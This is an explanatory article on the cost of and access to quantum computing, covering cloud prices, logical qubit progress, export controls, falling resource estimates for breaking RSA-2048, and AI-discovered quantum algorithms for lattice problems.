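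Schools can buy small quantum computers made for teaching. The Chinese company SpinQ sells desktop models with two or three qubits, which in 2022 cost from under $10,000 to about $60,000. They use atomic nuclei in a liquid as qubits, a method that doesn't work for large machines. Students can practise on real hardware, but any laptop can do the same calculations.

### Running a small job

IBM's *plans overview* describes a free plan with up to 10 minutes of computing time every 28 days. Since March 2026, active users have also been able to claim 180 extra minutes over a year. IBM charges occasional customers $96 a minute, so someone who used all the regular and extra free minutes in a year would get nearly $30,000 worth. The price falls to $48 a minute for customers who buy at least 5,200 minutes a year, a minimum of about $250,000.

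Amazon rents out other companies' quantum computers. It charges 30 cents each time a customer submits a circuit, plus a price for each run of the circuit, called a shot. Customers need many shots because each gives only one random string of bits. With 1,000 shots, an estimate of a probability near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Suppose a student wants to see how errors build up as a circuit gets longer. They run 20 versions of the circuit, each a different length, with 1,000 shots each. The table gives the cost at the August 2026 prices listed in AWS's *Amazon Braket*.

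| Machine | Price per shot | Cost of the experiment | Price to reserve for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigetti Cepheus | $0.000425 | $14.50 | $4,100 |
| IQM Garnet | $0.00145 | $35 | $3,000 |
| IQM Emerald | $0.0016 | $38 | $4,000 |
| AQT IBEX-Q1 | $0.0235 | $476 | $4,800 |
| IonQ Forte | $0.08 | $1,606 | $7,000 |

The same experiment costs about 110 times as much on IonQ's machine as on Rigetti's, though an hour on IonQ's machine costs less than twice as much. Most of the difference probably comes from speed. IonQ and AQT use trapped ions, which make fewer errors than superconducting circuits like Rigetti's but take far longer to complete each shot (one run of the program).

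Customers can choose from many suppliers. The reseller qBraid offers hardware from 18 providers, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*. IQM rents out its machines directly, giving customers some free credits each month and then charging from 30 cents a second, according to bsiegelwax's *Inside Amazon Braket's Dragon Cave*.

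### What the best machines can do

In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits to draw random samples from a very complicated distribution. IBM (2026) reports that this took about 15 minutes and would take infeasibly long with leading methods on ordinary computers. In earlier experiments of this kind, the answers became impossible to check as the task got harder. The new circuits have a structure that reveals errors, so the team could put a lower limit on how accurately the machine had worked. But nobody needs the samples, and the researchers chose the task because it is hard.

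Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios set a record in October for storing a logical qubit, with about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip in similar tests. Calculating with logical qubits is harder than storing them. Helios made about seven errors per 100,000 uses of a simple operation between two logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). Thomas Wong of Creighton University, quoted in the same article, estimates that known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits.

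Those qubits also have to last through a long calculation. The US Department of Energy wants a machine that can do 100,000 "hard operations" on 100 logical qubits by late 2028. The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026) reports that IBM has managed 438 of these operations on up to 70 logical qubits. The number of operations has to grow about 230-fold to meet the target.

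A few experiments have come closer to being useful. In 2025 JPMorganChase, Quantinuum and several laboratories generated random numbers on a 56-qubit machine and used supercomputers to certify that the numbers were random. The same year, D-Wave said it had simulated magnetic materials in a way no ordinary computer could, but other researchers soon reproduced some of the results on ordinary computers. There is still no clear case of a quantum computer finding, for example, a drug or material that could not have been found without one.

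### Who builds and owns them

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen builders of quantum computers. Google, IBM, Amazon, Rigetti and IQM are among those using superconducting circuits. IonQ and Quantinuum use trapped ions, QuEra and Infleqtion use neutral atoms, and PsiQuantum uses light. No company dominates quantum computing the way Nvidia dominates AI chips, partly because nobody knows which method will win.

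Builders of quantum computers own many of the best machines and rent out time on them. Most of the others belong to national laboratories, supercomputing centres and a few universities and companies. Most prices for whole machines are not public. IBM gives quotes on request. The company and its partners did not disclose the cost of the platform they launched in November with Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

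Known prices for quantum computers are high. Rigetti sold two nine-qubit systems for about $5.7 million in 2025, although a laptop can easily simulate nine qubits. Building a large machine costs far more. In 2024 the Australian and Queensland governments committed A$940 million to PsiQuantum, which plans to build one in Brisbane. The Department of Energy's competition is worth up to $215 million, according to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. The article adds that NEC, which made the first superconducting qubit in 1999, recently gave up on its eight-qubit machine.

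Some laboratories share their hardware designs. Fermilab in the United States publishes QICK, a design for the electronics that control qubits, and the Canadian non-profit Open Quantum Design is developing an open trapped-ion computer. These designs can save a university group a lot of work, but the group still needs physicists and expensive equipment, such as a refrigerator that cools a superconducting chip to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero.

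Governments also restrict who can buy the hardware. In September 2024 the United States introduced export licences for quantum computers above certain thresholds. A machine with 34 to 99 physical qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is very low, but one with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. The rules also cover some components and refrigerators, so they can hinder a foreign laboratory that wants to build its own machine. They barely affect students, whose teaching machines are far below the thresholds.

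### Is a logical qubit getting cheaper?

There doesn't seem to be a reliable price series for logical qubits. Cloud prices can't substitute for one, because customers pay for time or shots on a physical machine, whether or not it can correct its errors.

Cloud prices have not fallen consistently either. Amazon began renting out machines by the hour in late 2023. Constellation Research's *AWS launches Braket Direct with dedicated quantum computing instances, access to experts* lists hourly prices at that time of $7,000 for IonQ's Forte, $2,500 for QuEra's machine and $3,000 for Rigetti's. IonQ's and QuEra's prices are the same today, while Rigetti's newer machine costs $4,100. However, Rigetti's price per shot is less than half the $0.0009 that qBraid's *Shape your quantum future* lists for an older model.

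A price series would also need a standard product, but the number of physical qubits in a logical qubit varies enormously. Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 physical qubits, according to Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026). Quantinuum (2026) used 10 physical qubits for each logical qubit in one test on Helios and up to 37 in another. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, allows between 430 and 1,352 per logical qubit for a machine that could break a common form of encryption.

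The extra physical qubits reduce errors. Gidney's design requires each logical qubit to fail no more than once in 10^15 rounds of error checking, while the best one on Helios fails about five times in a million. On Helios, errors fell about 12-fold each time Quantinuum enlarged the logical qubit, from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then to 37. If that continued, nine more enlargements would reach Gidney's target, with 469 physical qubits for each logical one. A price that treated today's logical qubits as equal to those in Gidney's design would therefore be meaningless.

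### Breaking encryption with fewer qubits

The same task now needs a much smaller quantum computer, which is the best argument that quantum computing is getting cheaper. Researchers often test this on RSA-2048, an encryption method that protects online banking, among other things. Its public key contains a number about 617 digits long, the product of two secret prime numbers. Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that an ordinary computer would need many trillions of years to find those primes.

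In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a much faster quantum method. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, demonstrate its original form on the number 77:

1. Choose a number, such as 18. Divide each of its powers by 77 and keep the remainders, which begin 18, 16, 57.
2. Find the first power that leaves a remainder of 1. Here it is the 30th. For a large number, this is the only step that needs a quantum computer.
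3. Take the remainder for half that power, the 15th, which is 43. Subtract 1 to get 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Add 1 to get 44, which shares the factor 11.

So 77 is 7 times 11. Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one simply tries another.

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), Gidney and Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. The table compares their estimate with later ones, including the one in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026).

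| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | A grid in which each qubit connects to its nearest neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | Many more connections, some of them long |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that almost never suffer one kind of error |

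Gidney's 2025 saving came entirely from better methods. Doing the arithmetic on small remainders instead of full-length numbers cut the logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. Gidney also stores idle logical qubits more densely:

- 1,280 idle logical qubits at 430 physical qubits each take 550,400.
- 131 active ones at 1,352 each take 177,112.
- The area that carries out the operations takes 170,352.

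That makes 897,864 in total, which Gidney rounds up to a million. But the calculation takes about five days instead of eight hours.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number another tenfold without assuming different hardware, and both 2026 estimates in the table assume it. *The Pinnacle Architecture* uses error-correcting codes that pack in more logical qubits, but each physical qubit must connect to as many as ten others. Babbush and colleagues, who include Gidney, point out that nobody has thoroughly simulated these codes or found an efficient way to decode their errors. They think a simpler machine with half a million qubits would probably be easier to build. Most of them work for Google, which builds the simpler kind, but their objection is reasonable.

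Pappalardo and colleagues mostly work for Alice & Bob, a French company that develops "cat qubits", which naturally resist bit flips, in which a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. The estimate of 22,593 qubits assumes that a qubit lasts about 100 years between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it lasted only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000.

The estimates have therefore fallen almost 900-fold since 2019, but only the first 20-fold fall compares similar machines. That 20-fold fall is the closest quantum equivalent to the falling price of a fixed AI capability. However, people can already buy the AI capability, whereas nobody has a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048. Helios has 98 physical qubits, and IBM's Nighthawk has 120.

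### Why the owner still decides

If each physical qubit, with its share of the equipment, cost $10,000 (a figure invented for illustration), a machine with 20 million qubits would cost $200 billion, one with a million would cost $10 billion, and one with 100,000 would cost $1 billion. Many more governments and companies could afford the smallest machine, so reducing the number of qubits needed would widen access among very rich organisations. The saving would be smaller if better-connected qubits cost more to make.

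Anyone who doesn't own the machine would have to rent it. If it cost $1 billion and lasted five years, the owner would have to charge about $17 million a month to recover that cost, and *The Pinnacle Architecture* allows about a month to break one key. Anyone can download the code that Gidney published with the 2025 estimate, but the owner could refuse to run it, just as a DNA supplier can refuse an order.

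Researchers have also become less willing to publish their designs. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the encryption behind Bitcoin in minutes. They withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that correctly computed the most demanding part of the attack for 9,000 random inputs. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, gives the estimate as one of two reasons he now considers the switch to quantum-resistant encryption more urgent (*A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*).

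### Algorithms that nobody can run yet

AI is now producing quantum algorithms too. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results that an unreleased Claude model found. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are secure only if problems of this kind are hard even for a quantum computer.

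The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so for large enough problems it beats any method whose running time grows exponentially. It can still be far slower at the sizes people use. Suppose, in a made-up example, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)^4). At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^4096. They are equally fast at *n* = 65,536, and the new one is faster beyond that.

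The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that Anthropic's attack does not break either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. At the sizes the standards use, the attack needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions. The attack is not relatively more effective against the stronger versions, because they add blocks to the lattice but keep each block's size at 256.

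The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It still advises organisations to keep switching to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far fewer resources. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, also said on 3 December that it remained confident in the new standards.

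Anyone can download Anthropic's papers and build on the ideas, but nobody can run the algorithm at a useful size, even if they own one of today's quantum computers.

People outside the AI companies can also make such discoveries. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents an algorithm for a related problem. GPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in a July 2026 conversation with the paper's author, who then checked and simplified it. The author says the algorithm does not break standard lattice encryption.

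Language models also help reduce the resources a future machine would need. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used them to search for better circuits for breaking RSA-2048. Toffoli gates are among the most resource-intensive operations on an error-corrected machine, and Gidney's 2025 design needed about 6.5 billion. The new circuits need fewer than a billion but still require more than a thousand logical qubits.
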